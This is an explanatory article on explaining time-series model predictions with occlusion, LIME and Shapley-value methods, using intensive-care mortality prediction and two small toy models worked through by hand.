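# Explaining time-series models: the cost, accuracy and stability of gradient, Shapley and perturbation methods

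## What does it mean to explain a prediction made from a time series?

Explaining a prediction made from a time series means identifying which recorded values led the model to its output and how much each one contributed. The standard example is from intensive care. Monitors and laboratories record a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, blood lactate and other variables over the first 48 hours of a stay, and a neural network uses that record to estimate the probability that the patient will die in hospital. If the estimate is 0.7, the clinician will want to know which readings made it so high and which hours they came from.

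Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, built a public benchmark for this task and three related ones, using 42,276 stays from MIMIC-III, a freely accessible database of intensive-care records. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, prepared their own version with 22,988 admissions and ran fourteen explanation methods on it, one of them new. In their examples of patients who died and whom the model had flagged, the new method gave its highest scores to lactate. Doctors already associate high lactate with death, so the explanation is medically plausible. It is faithful only if the model in fact relied on lactate, and a network can reach a sensible prediction in a way that no doctor would.

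### A table in, a table of scores out

The patient's record is a table with T rows, one per time step, and D columns, one per variable. Each entry is an input cell, the value of one variable at one time. In the data of Jang and colleagues, T is 48 and D is 32, giving 1,536 cells. An attribution is a number representing how much one cell contributed to one prediction, so the full explanation is another table of the same shape. Software usually draws it as a heatmap.

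The scores apply only to this prediction for this patient. They do not show what matters for mortality in general or what would help the patient. A high score for lactate means that the model's output depends on the lactate reading, but lowering lactate might do nothing for the patient. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list confusing a feature's influence on the model with its effect on the real outcome as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

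Some methods give signed attribution scores, and others give unsigned ones. If a high lactate raises the predicted risk and a steady blood pressure lowers it by the same amount, their signed scores are equal and opposite, but their unsigned scores are identical. The general-purpose methods LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all give signed scores. Jang and colleagues point out that many methods designed specifically for time series do not. A clinician who sees only unsigned scores cannot tell whether a reading raised or lowered the predicted risk.

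"Contributed" also needs a point of comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline plays that part here. It is a reference series x′, often all zeros or all averages, that stands for "this information is absent". Many methods then satisfy a property called completeness:

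sum of all attributions = F(x) − F(x′)

where F is the model's output and x the actual input. If the baseline patient has a predicted risk of 0.1 and the real one 0.7, the 1,536 scores must add up to 0.6. This is a useful check on the bookkeeping, but a weak one. A method that gave the entire 0.6 to one cell picked at random would pass it.

### What the models are, and what one can get out of them

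*Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the three kinds of neural network that most experiments in this field use. A recurrent network processes the series in order. At each step it combines the current readings with its hidden state, a list of numbers summarising the earlier steps, to compute a new state. The LSTM and the GRU are recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the old state is kept. A temporal convolutional network slides small learned filters along the series. The filters are causal, so later readings cannot affect earlier results, and dilated, meaning they skip steps to reach further back. A Transformer compares every time step with every other and weights them accordingly. It needs extra information about position because the comparison ignores order, and in the original design the computation it needs grows with the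 square of the series length.

Two operations matter more to an explanation method than these differences. A forward pass evaluates the model once, turning a series into a prediction. A backward pass starts from the prediction and applies the chain rule back through the layers to compute the derivative of the output with respect to every input cell. Each derivative measures how fast the output would change if that cell moved slightly. A forward pass on an altered record therefore gives one new number about the model, while a backward pass gives 1,536, one for each input cell.

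### Sorting the methods

Attribution methods differ in how much access to the model they need. Feature occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP need only its outputs. They alter the input and record how the prediction changes, so they also work on a model behind a remote interface, or on one without useful derivatives, such as an ensemble of decision trees. Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP need gradients, and DeepLIFT also needs the activations inside the network. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, make the same distinction between methods that use a model's internals and methods that treat it as a black box.

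The other way is by what the method tries to estimate, and this cuts across the first.

| Method | Access needed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Feature occlusion | Outputs | The change in the output when the baseline replaces a cell or window |
| LIME | Outputs | The weights of a simple linear model that imitates the network on masked copies of the input |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | Shapley values: a cell's average effect when cells join the baseline in every possible order |
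| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | The average gradient on a straight path from baseline to input, times the distance each cell travels |
| GradSHAP | Gradients | The same kind of quantity, averaged over several baselines, as an approximation to Shapley values |
| DeepLIFT | Gradients and activations | Each cell's share of the difference from the baseline output, passed back layer by layer |

A method's name does not always show how it works. KernelSHAP and GradSHAP are both meant to approximate SHAP values, but KernelSHAP perturbs inputs and uses no gradients, while GradSHAP is closely related to Integrated Gradients. Captum, a library that implements most of these methods for PyTorch, lists GradSHAP in its *algorithms comparison matrix*, under the name GradientSHAP, as a gradient method that approximates SHAP values. The SHAP library's documentation describes its own version as an extension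 of Integrated Gradients and notes that plain Integrated Gradients values are "a bit different from SHAP values".

Published classifications differ for the same reason. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues class GradSHAP as a gradient method and put a sampling estimate of Shapley values under "other", although it works only by altering inputs. Zhao and colleagues put LIME-type methods in a separate class, approximation, while García-García and colleagues count LIME as a perturbation method. None of these classifications is wrong, because they sort methods by different criteria.

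Two methods that both satisfy completeness can still give different attributions, because they estimate different quantities. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients credits the whole change to the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. The Shapley value itself depends on how absent inputs are defined. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) separates a version that fills them in from one fixed baseline from a version that averages over baselines drawn at random. When two heatmaps disagree, one may be wrong, or both may be correct estimates of different quantities. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and ask anyone who publishes a heatmap to publish its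 assumptions too.

### What is particular to time series

All of this also applies to images and loan applications, but time series add further problems, starting with size. The mortality example, with 1,536 cells, is fairly small. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) uses 76 features per hour for the same 48 hours, or 3,648 cells, and one of the activity-recognition sets in Jang and colleagues' tests has 600 steps of 17 variables, or 10,200 cells. Occluding cells one at a time takes one forward pass per cell. Trying every subset of 1,536 cells is infeasible because the number of subsets has 463 digits.

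Some hospital models avoid the problem by shrinking the table first. In *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction*, Britsch, Britsch and colleagues (2025) condensed each day of data from 9,786 intensive-care patients into summary features such as medians, minima and maxima, with 131 features for the first day. They computed SHAP values for the daily predictions and added together those that belonged to the same measurement. A clinician can read the result quickly and follow it from day to day, but it no longer shows which hour mattered.

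Neighbouring cells also tend to carry the same information. A heart rate at three o'clock is much like the one at four, and if a model uses only the later reading, it is unclear what score the earlier one should get. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) illustrates this with a two-step series in which the second reading is always a fixed multiple of the first. One model uses the second reading alone. Another adds a term that measures any departure from the fixed multiple. That term is zero for every series that can occur, so the two models always agree on such series. Yet KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients both gave the earlier reading a score of 0.00 under the model without the term and 0.20 under the model with it, and none of the eight methods tested gave it zero under both.

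The paper counts this as a failure, but that can be disputed. The two models are different functions and would give different predictions on a series that broke the rule. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical attributions only for models that agree on all inputs, including impossible ones. Whether this is a failure depends on whether an explanation should describe the function or its behaviour on data that actually arise. The second seems closer to what a clinician would be asking for. Either way, the example shows that the division of credit among correlated neighbours can depend on records that no patient will ever produce.

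Such records are off-distribution inputs, meaning altered series unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on them may mean little. Replacing a single heart-rate reading with zero is enough to create one, because the table then describes a heart that stopped for an hour and resumed. The problem also affects gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients, which evaluates the model on a sequence of intermediate series between baseline and input. Jang and colleagues object that scaling every reading down towards zero can produce series unlike any in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same worry about the Shapley value, which mixes cells from the input with cells from the baseline.

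Time series rarely have an obvious baseline. A black picture represents the absence of information reasonably well for an image classifier, but a blood pressure of zero is a dangerously abnormal reading. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021), which uses data on prostate cancer, notes that it makes little sense to define a patient whose features contain no information, and uses the average patient instead. The scores then explain why this patient differs from the average. That comparison is reasonable, but a clinician may want to know why the patient looks worse than yesterday, which would require yesterday's record as the baseline.

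Finally, people cannot judge the resulting heatmaps by eye. If a method highlights the sky in a picture of a dog, anyone can see that something is wrong with the method or the model. Ismail and colleagues note that multivariate series do not allow this check. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) explains that series often lack obvious semantic features, so even simple attributions are hard to interpret without domain expertise.

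*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can use a heatmap to predict a classifier's decisions. The study showed 200 people artificial series of 200 steps. Each series contained a peak or a valley 30 steps long, hidden in random movement, that determined a simulated classifier's decision, and a heatmap marked its location. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the decisions for 20 new series. With fully correct heatmaps, they were right 69% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern afterwards. When the highlighted region overlapped the true one by 55%, the average fell to 52.5%. The comparison between full and 85% overlap was inconclusive. The task was hard by design, since the random movement could mask the pattern and participants had no domain knowledge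 to help them, so a cardiologist reading a heart trace might do much better. Still, if people struggle to use a correct heatmap, they are unlikely to notice when one is somewhat wrong.

### Two models small enough to check by hand

Simple examples are therefore useful, because we can check their explanations by arithmetic instead of by eye. The two models below take only two input cells, x₁ and x₂, which we can think of as successive readings of a single variable. Both models use the baseline (0, 0), where their output is 0.

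Model A has two redundant readings:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), at the input (1, 1)

The model outputs 1. Either reading alone would be enough to produce that output, just as one of two neighbouring heart-rate values might be enough to trigger an alarm.

Model B has an interaction, meaning that the effect of one reading depends on the value of the other:

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁² · x₂, at the input (2, 3)

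Model B's output is 12. Neither reading affects the output when the other is zero, and because one reading is squared, the two affect it differently. A method that satisfies completeness must give scores that sum to 1 for model A and 12 for model B.

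## How do feature occlusion and LIME work on a sequence?

Feature occlusion and LIME both need only the model's outputs. Occlusion alters one part of the series at a time and measures how the output changes, while LIME alters many random combinations of parts and fits a simple formula to the results.

### Occlusion, one piece at a time

Take the patient with a predicted risk of 0.7. Choose one input cell, say the heart rate at hour 40, replace it with a baseline value and run the model on the altered record. If the risk comes out at 0.62, the cell's score is 0.08. Then restore the reading and move on to the next cell. In general:

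score of cell i = F(x) − F(x with cell i replaced)

A positive score means that the reading raised the output compared with its replacement. Some versions discard the sign. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) describes occlusion as measuring the absolute change in the predicted probabilities.

Hiding a single hour's reading often changes the model's output very little, so it is common to hide a window of several hours at once. Ismail and colleagues define occlusion in terms of such contiguous regions, and call it feature ablation when features are replaced singly or in chosen groups. The stride is the distance the window moves between runs. On 48 hourly readings of one variable, a six-hour window with a stride of six gives eight separate blocks. With a stride of one, it gives 43 overlapping windows, and each cell belongs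 to up to six of them. The Captum library averages the changes from all the windows that contain a cell.

A long window can capture a pattern that spans several hours, but its score does not show which hour mattered. A short stride only partly helps. The heatmap looks smoother and more detailed, but an unimportant hour next to an important one still gets a high average score because most windows that contain it also contain its neighbour.

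### What goes in the gap

A network built for 48 hours of data usually cannot accept 47, so something has to fill the gap. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) compares six fills. Zero is the simplest, but it can create a large jump at the edges of the window. An average, taken either for that time step or over all steps, makes the jump smaller. (If the data have already been rescaled to average zero, zero is the average.) Two more fills use random noise centred on one of these averages. The sixth is the matching stretch of a real series from the dataset.

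A real stretch from another series looks realistic by itself, but the score then describes how the model tells the two series apart, and it can miss important features that both share. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore average over several replacement series. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026), a method that scores segments, fills the gap with a straight line to avoid jumps.

The choice of replacement value can make a large difference, and drawing it from the data looks much safer than using uniform noise. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) tested a version of occlusion that replaces a reading with uniform noise, a random value from a fixed range. They also introduced augmented feature occlusion, which draws the replacement from the values that the same variable takes in the data. Their simplest test used artificial series in which the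 correct label changes as soon as one particular variable spikes. They scored each method by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every relevant reading ranks above every irrelevant one. Uniform noise scored 0.894 and augmented occlusion 0.932. When Leung and colleagues repeated the comparison on spike data, augmented occlusion scored 0.944 but uniform noise only 0.187, with a spread across the five test splits larger than the score itself.

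Even a replacement value taken from the data can clash with its surroundings. A heart rate of 60 is ordinary, but not for one hour in the middle of a steady 130. A conditional generator, a second model trained to produce plausible values given other parts of the series, is meant to prevent this. FIT, by Tonekaboni and colleagues, keeps a new reading, uses the generator to fill in the other variables at that step, and measures how much of the latest shift in the prediction the reading explains. WinIT, by Leung and colleagues, hides a variable from one time step onwards, then only from the next step onwards, and scores the first step by the difference between the two effects.

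Replacing a reading with a realistic value can hide how much the model relies on it. If the heart rate has been 130 for ten hours, a good generator will fill in the eleventh hour with something close to 130, and the prediction will barely change however heavily the model relies on that hour. The resulting score measures what the reading added to the readings before it. Filling with the average would instead measure how far an abnormal heart rate moved the prediction. A clinician might reasonably want either measure, although filling with the average produces a less plausible record.

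When a model gives a new prediction at every time step, occlusion also requires choosing which predictions to compare. In a variant of the spike test, Leung and colleagues delayed the change of label until some steps after the spike. Both versions of occlusion dropped to 0.005, while WinIT, which also uses later predictions, scored 0.996. Occlusion probably failed because both versions compared predictions only at the time step of the altered reading, before the spike had any effect.

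### Permutation is a different measurement

Feature permutation also replaces values, but it takes the replacements from other series by shuffling. In the classical form that García-García and colleagues describe, one shuffles a variable across the whole dataset and measures how much accuracy the model loses. The method needs the correct answers and gives each variable a single score for the whole dataset, so it cannot show why a particular patient received a risk of 0.7.

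The version in the benchmark of Ismail and colleagues is closer to occlusion. It shuffles each feature among the series in a batch and records the change in output, so every series gets its own scores. The replacement values are much like those in augmented occlusion, except that they depend on which other patients are in the batch. García-García and colleagues warn that simple shuffling also destroys the dependence between successive values, so it does not prevent off-distribution inputs.

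### Where occlusion miscounts

The two small models show how occlusion scores readings that act together. Model A returns min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1). Replacing either reading with zero leaves the output at 1, because the other is sufficient alone. Occlusion therefore gives both readings a score of 0, although hiding both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Model B returns x₁² · x₂, which is 12 at the input (2, 3). Replacing either reading with zero reduces the output to 0, so each reading gets a score of 12. The scores add up to 24, twice the output they are supposed to explain.

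These look like opposite mistakes, but the arithmetic behind them is the same. With two readings, the whole change from the baseline splits into three parts:

F(x) − F(x′) = a₁ + a₂ + a₁₂

The term a₁ is the effect of adding only the first reading to the baseline, a₂ is the effect of adding only the second, and a₁₂ is the remaining effect when both are present. Hiding the first reading removes a₁ and a₁₂, and hiding the second removes a₂ and a₁₂, so occlusion always counts the joint part twice. In model B the readings do nothing alone and the joint part is 12, so the total is 12 too high. In model A each reading alone adds 1, but the joint part is −1 because the second reading adds nothing once the first is present. Occlusion subtracts that 1 from each reading's score, leaving both with zero credit.

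Cases like model A are common in real series. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that removing a single measurement does not remove its effect when successive observations are correlated, and Leung and colleagues designed WinIT around the same problem. A window covering both readings would correctly give the pair a score of 1 in model A and 12 in model B, but it would not divide the credit between them. WinIT divides it by subtraction. With zeros in place of its generator and only the final prediction considered, it would give the two readings 1 and 0 in model A, and 0 and 12 in model B. Both totals are correct, but the split depends entirely on the order of the readings in time, because within each model, removing either reading alone has the same effect.

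### LIME, many pieces at once

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for any model whose inputs divide into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of an image. In a time series, the parts are cells or, more often, segments. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write the original series as a list of ones, with one entry for each part.
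2. Make many masks by changing random entries to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues draw the number of parts to keep at random, and then which parts.
3. Turn each mask back into a series, keeping the parts marked 1 and filling those marked 0, and run the model on it.
4. Give each masked copy a proximity weight π, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the mask. Its coefficients are the attributions.

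This linear formula is known as the surrogate. For n parts it has the form

g(m) = b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

where m is the mask, b is the intercept and the w's are the attributions. (Ribeiro and colleagues write it without the intercept, which common implementations include.) The fit minimises

sum over all copies of π · (F(copy) − g(m))² + penalty

LIME weights the error on each copy by π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. An error on a nearby copy therefore counts more than the same error on a distant one.

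The penalty keeps the explanation short. In the original method, it limits the explanation to at most K non-zero coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues approximate this limit by selecting K parts with the Lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitting those K by ordinary least squares. Several versions for time series instead use ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients but rarely makes any of them zero.

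LIME's short list can mislead when the signal is spread out. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) tested LIME on artificial series whose class depended partly on a sine wave running through the whole series. A single run highlighted only scattered pieces of the wave, but adding up 100 runs with different random seeds recovered all of it. Model A has the same problem on a smaller scale when K = 1, because LIME must pick arbitrarily between two interchangeable readings.

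### LIME on the two small models

With two readings there are only four masks, so there is no need to sample. If we weight all four equally and leave out the penalty, the best linear fit for model A has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 and an intercept of 0.25. For model B, the coefficients are 6 and 6 and the intercept is −3.

| Readings kept | Model A | Surrogate for A | Model B | Surrogate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
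| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −3 |
| First only | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 12 | 9 |

This improves on occlusion. In both models, each reading gets its own effect plus half of the joint effect, so the two readings in model A now share the credit, and the scores in model B no longer add up to twice the output.

The scores add up to 1 and 12, as completeness requires, but this is a coincidence of having two parts with equal weights. With more than two interchangeable readings, the total falls as the series repeats the same information more often. If model A is extended to three such readings, min(1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃) at the input (1, 1, 1), and all eight masks are weighted equally, each reading scores 0.25 and the total is 0.75. With ten such readings, each scores 1/512, and together they account for about 2% of an output that they fully determine.

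The table also shows that LIME doesn't guarantee completeness. If its surrogate matched the model both with everything hidden and with nothing hidden, the coefficients would add up to the difference between those two outputs. LIME's regression doesn't force a match in either case, and here the surrogate misses both. For model B's actual input, it predicts 9, while the model returns 12. A different set of weights that does force both matches turns LIME into KernelSHAP.

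With proximity weights, the scores no longer add up to the change in the model's output, even for a series of two readings. Suppose the weight halves with each hidden reading, so the full series has weight 1, the two copies with one reading hidden have weight ½ each, and the copy with both hidden has weight ¼. Model A's scores become ⅓ and ⅓, which total ⅔, and model B's become 8 and 8, which total 16.

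The scores depend heavily on the size of that reduction. If every hidden reading multiplies the weight by ε, each score is ε/(1 + ε) in model A and 12/(1 + ε) in model B. Setting ε to 1 gives the equal-weight results. As ε approaches zero, the scores approach 0 and 12, which are the occlusion scores. A very narrow neighbourhood therefore turns LIME into occlusion, with the same double counting. Users determine where the scores fall between the equal-weight and occlusion results when they set σ, often without knowing it.

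A linear surrogate cannot reproduce either model at any setting, because both contain a joint effect. With equal weights, it accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the four outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits alongside the explanation. That seems like the minimum to ask for, since you can't tell from the coefficients alone whether the fit is good or bad.

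### What "nearby" means for a series

The proximity weights need a measure of distance, and a time series has no obvious one. García-García and colleagues ask whether "local" should mean adjacent points in time or points with similar past values. The simplest measure counts how many parts are hidden, so a copy of a heart trace with a flat stretch hidden is as far from the original as a copy with the heartbeat hidden.

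One can instead compare the filled-in series themselves with the original. *Source code for lime_timeseries*, from the DIANNA explanation library, offers three distance measures. Cosine distance, the default, compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their scale, so a series with every reading halved counts as identical to the original. Euclidean distance compares the readings step by step. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses the two series along the time axis to find their best match, then adds up the remaining differences. A series whose peak arrives an hour late is far from the original in Euclidean distance but close to it after warping.

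Warping suits tasks that depend on the shape of a peak but not on its timing. In intensive care, a late drop in blood pressure may mean something different from an early one, so warping could treat two records as neighbours when the model is right to separate them. LIME's explanation depends on the choice of distance, so a heatmap is hard to interpret if the distance isn't stated.

### Why the pieces are usually segments

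Masking single cells works badly for LIME. The mortality example has 1,536 cells, so a fit on 1,000 masked copies would have more unknown coefficients than observations. Neighbouring cells also repeat one another, so each gets only a small share of the credit, as in the ten-reading version of model A. Masking whole segments partly solves both problems, because it leaves fewer coefficients to estimate and hides the repeated readings together. It also gives people something larger than a single reading to look at.

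It remains to decide where to cut the series into segments. An image has patches of similar colour, but a series rarely has visible borders. LEFTIST, a 2019 adaptation of LIME, uses segments with a fixed length and position. FZI's *LEFTIST*, a software version from a German research centre, uses ten equal segments by default. Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021) object in *TS-MULE* that fixed borders can split a meaningful pattern, and they offer five alternatives. One makes later segments longer. Three use the matrix profile, which records how closely each short stretch resembles its best match elsewhere in the series, and place borders where that resemblance changes. The fifth sorts the values into a few levels and starts a new segment whenever the level changes.

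*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) treats where to cut the series as one of three open questions, along with how to perturb it realistically and how to define its neighbourhood. As a University of Würzburg lecture describes it, the method slides a window along the series, finds the most similar other window for each position, and groups adjacent windows that match each other. To hide a segment, it finds a frequency that persists through the series and fills the gap with that background signal. It then computes distances with dynamic time warping and coefficients with ridge regression. The lecture adds that the results depend heavily on the segmentation and sampling, and that no theoretical analysis of the method exists.

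Equal segments are a sensible default, because more elaborate ways of cutting the series have not clearly justified their extra complexity. In preliminary forecasting tests by Schlegel and colleagues, equal segments worked well on inputs of 24 steps, while borders from the matrix profile did better on inputs of 72. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test of eight segmentation methods on five datasets and four classifiers. The number of segments mattered more than the method of cutting, and equal lengths were usually the best choice, with some exceptions. The test used Shapley values rather than LIME, but both methods mask the same segments, so the result probably carries over.

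The number of segments is harder to choose. Mujkanovic and colleagues show that using very few segments can merge separate peaks into one block with a misleading score, while using too many makes the fitted coefficients noisy. In their experiments, they used one segment for every five time steps, up to 30 segments.

Converting segment scores back to cell scores also takes care. If a six-hour segment scores 0.3 and the heatmap shows 0.3 for each hour, the hours add up to 1.8. Papadeas and colleagues divide the score by the segment's length, which would give 0.05 per hour here, and found that this improved the measured quality of the explanations in the vast majority of cases. Dividing preserves the total but assumes that every hour in the segment contributed equally, which nobody has tested for that patient.

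The units can be events or frequency bands instead of segments of time. *L2GTX* (2026) builds on a relative of LIME that describes each masked copy by its events, such as rises, falls and peaks, and fits the regression to groups of similar events. An explanation can then refer to a steep rise early in the series instead of hours six to twelve. This helps only if the model responds to events. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that when a classifier relies on frequencies, removing a spike also changes the frequencies, and the spike gets a high score for that indirect effect. For such models, they mask frequency bands instead of stretches of time.

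## How do Shapley-value methods work on a sequence?

WinIT divided the credit in each small model according to which reading came first in time. Shapley-value methods add inputs to the baseline one at a time and record how much each one changes the output. They then average each input's changes over every possible order, which avoids favouring any one order.

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. In a time series, a player is a single input cell or any group of cells that the method keeps or hides together. For a set of players S, v(S) is the model's output when the players in S keep their original values and the rest are replaced.

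### Averaging over orders

With two readings there are only two orders, so we can write out every change for the small models.

| Order of joining | A: first reading | A: second reading | B: first reading | B: second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Second, then first | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |

Each order accounts for the whole change in the output, 1 in model A and 12 in model B, so the averages satisfy completeness.

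Equal-weight LIME gave the same scores, but the two methods agree only because there are two readings. In min(1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃) at the input (1, 1, 1), the first reading to join gets the full 1. Each reading comes first in a third of the orders, so it scores ⅓, compared with 0.25 under equal-weight LIME. With ten interchangeable readings, each scores 1/10 instead of 1/512. The individual scores still shrink as more readings repeat the same information, but their total stays at 1.

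M players have M! orders, but many of them give the same comparison. What matters for player i is which players joined before it. Collecting the orders by that set gives the usual formula for the Shapley value φᵢ:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of players in S. They can join in |S|! orders before i, and the remaining players can join in (M − |S| − 1)! orders after it. The weight is therefore the fraction of all orders in which exactly the players in S come before i. With three players, the weights are ⅓ for the empty set, ⅙ for each of the two sets with one player, and ⅓ for the set with both other players.

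### Why this division and no other

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions, which *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) sets out alongside both forms of the calculation. The scores must add up to the change in output (completeness). Two players that always change the output by the same amount must get the same score (symmetry). A player that never changes the output must get zero (the dummy condition). If a model is the sum of two others, its scores must be the sums of theirs (linearity).

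Only one answer satisfies these conditions because the output can be split into separate effects, and the conditions determine how each effect is shared. With two readings, there are single effects and a joint effect; with more players, there are also joint effects of three or more. If an effect worth a appears only when all k members of a group are present, players outside the group get nothing under the dummy condition. The members get equal shares by symmetry, and each share is a/k by completeness. By linearity, each player's total is the sum of its shares of all the effects. In model B, each reading gets 6 from the joint effect of 12. In model A, each reading gets its own effect of 1 plus half of the joint effect of −1.

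In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived the same formula from slightly different requirements and named the resulting attributions SHAP values. One requirement, consistency, is that a player's score must not fall if the model changes so that the player contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They conclude that additive methods not based on Shapley values must violate either completeness or consistency. LIME with proximity weights failed completeness on both small models earlier.

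The uniqueness result applies only once we have fixed v by choosing the players and deciding what replaces the absent ones. The calculation also uses only two states for each player, present or absent. Model B squares only its first reading, yet both readings score 6, because the output is 0 whenever either is absent and the method never tries values in between.

### Two ways to estimate the values

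An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of players, and M players form 2^M sets. Ten players need 1,024 model runs and 20 need about a million. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) explains forecasts made from 24 hours of 14 weather variables, or 336 cells. If each cell is a player, there are 2^336 sets, a number with 102 digits. Practical methods therefore evaluate only a sample of the sets.

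Permutation sampling, which the Captum library calls Shapley Value Sampling, follows the definition of the Shapley value directly. It draws a random order, starts with every player hidden, restores the players one by one, and records how much the output changes each time. One pass takes M + 1 model runs and produces one estimate for each player. Averaging over more orders improves the estimates, but the typical error falls only with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

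The changes along any single order add up to the full change in output. Permutation sampling therefore satisfies completeness after one pass, when the individual scores may still be far off. This means users can't determine whether the sampling has run for long enough by checking the total.

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues improve the sampling by following each random order with its reverse. If a model contains only single and pairwise effects, as models A and B do, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. For a pure three-way effect, the estimate from one such pair has a variance of 1/18, compared with 1/9 for two unrelated orders. The benefit varied across nonlinear forecasters and was small for a Transformer predicting exchange rates.

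KernelSHAP instead turns the problem into a regression. It follows LIME's procedure but drops the penalty and gives a mask that keeps s of the M players the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of masks that keep s players. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the linear surrogate to match the model both with everything hidden and with nothing hidden. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression on all the masks with these weights returns exactly the Shapley values.

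The Shapley kernel gives the most weight to masks that keep very few or nearly all of the players, whereas LIME's weights fall steadily as a mask hides more of the series. With ten players, a mask that keeps one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. The heavily weighted masks are the most informative about individual players, since they show what one player does alone or what removing it does to an almost complete series.

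For model A, forcing the surrogate to match the model with neither reading present and with both present sets its intercept to 0 and makes its coefficients add up to 1. The two remaining masks, which each keep one reading, have equal weight, so the best fit is 0.5 and 0.5. The same steps give 6 and 6 for model B. These coefficients are the exact Shapley values, even though the surrogate fits both models poorly when only one reading is present. With either reading alone, it predicts 0.5 for model A, which returns 1, and 6 for model B, which returns 0.

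In tests by Lundberg and Lee, KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than permutation sampling to reach similar accuracy. However, the sampling method they compared it with estimated each player's value separately, while the passes described above score all players from the same runs. Neither estimator needs access to the model's internals. DeepSHAP and GradSHAP do, so the next section covers them with the gradient methods.

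### What stands in for an absent player

The simplest choice is a fixed baseline, as in the two small models. The scores then explain why the output for this patient differs from that for one reference patient.

Marginal filling draws the absent values from background data, usually the training set, without regard to the values that remain. This gives the same scores as running the fixed-baseline calculation with many real patients as baselines and averaging the results. It is suited to showing which values the model used to distinguish this patient from the patients in the data. But the filled record may join one patient's first day to another's second, and may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

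Conditional filling draws the absent values from their distribution given the values that remain. If the heart rate was 130 at three o'clock, the replacement for the four o'clock reading will usually be close to 130. A reading's score therefore includes the information it carries about other readings, and measures how much knowing that reading helps predict the model's output.

Suppose two readings are always equal and average 0, and a model returns the second. For a patient whose readings are both 1, marginal filling gives the first reading a score of 0 and the second a score of 1, because the model ignores the first. Conditional filling gives each 0.5, because knowing either reading is enough to know the output. The two models in the earlier example received different explanations even though they agree on every possible series. Conditional filling would give them the same explanation,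 since it never evaluates an impossible series, but it would credit the earlier reading even in the model that does not use it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same effect on health-survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Marginal values gave body mass index no credit because the model did not use it, while conditional values gave it credit because it is correlated with variables the model used. Conditional values could therefore help an auditor find a model that depends indirectly on a characteristic its developers left out.

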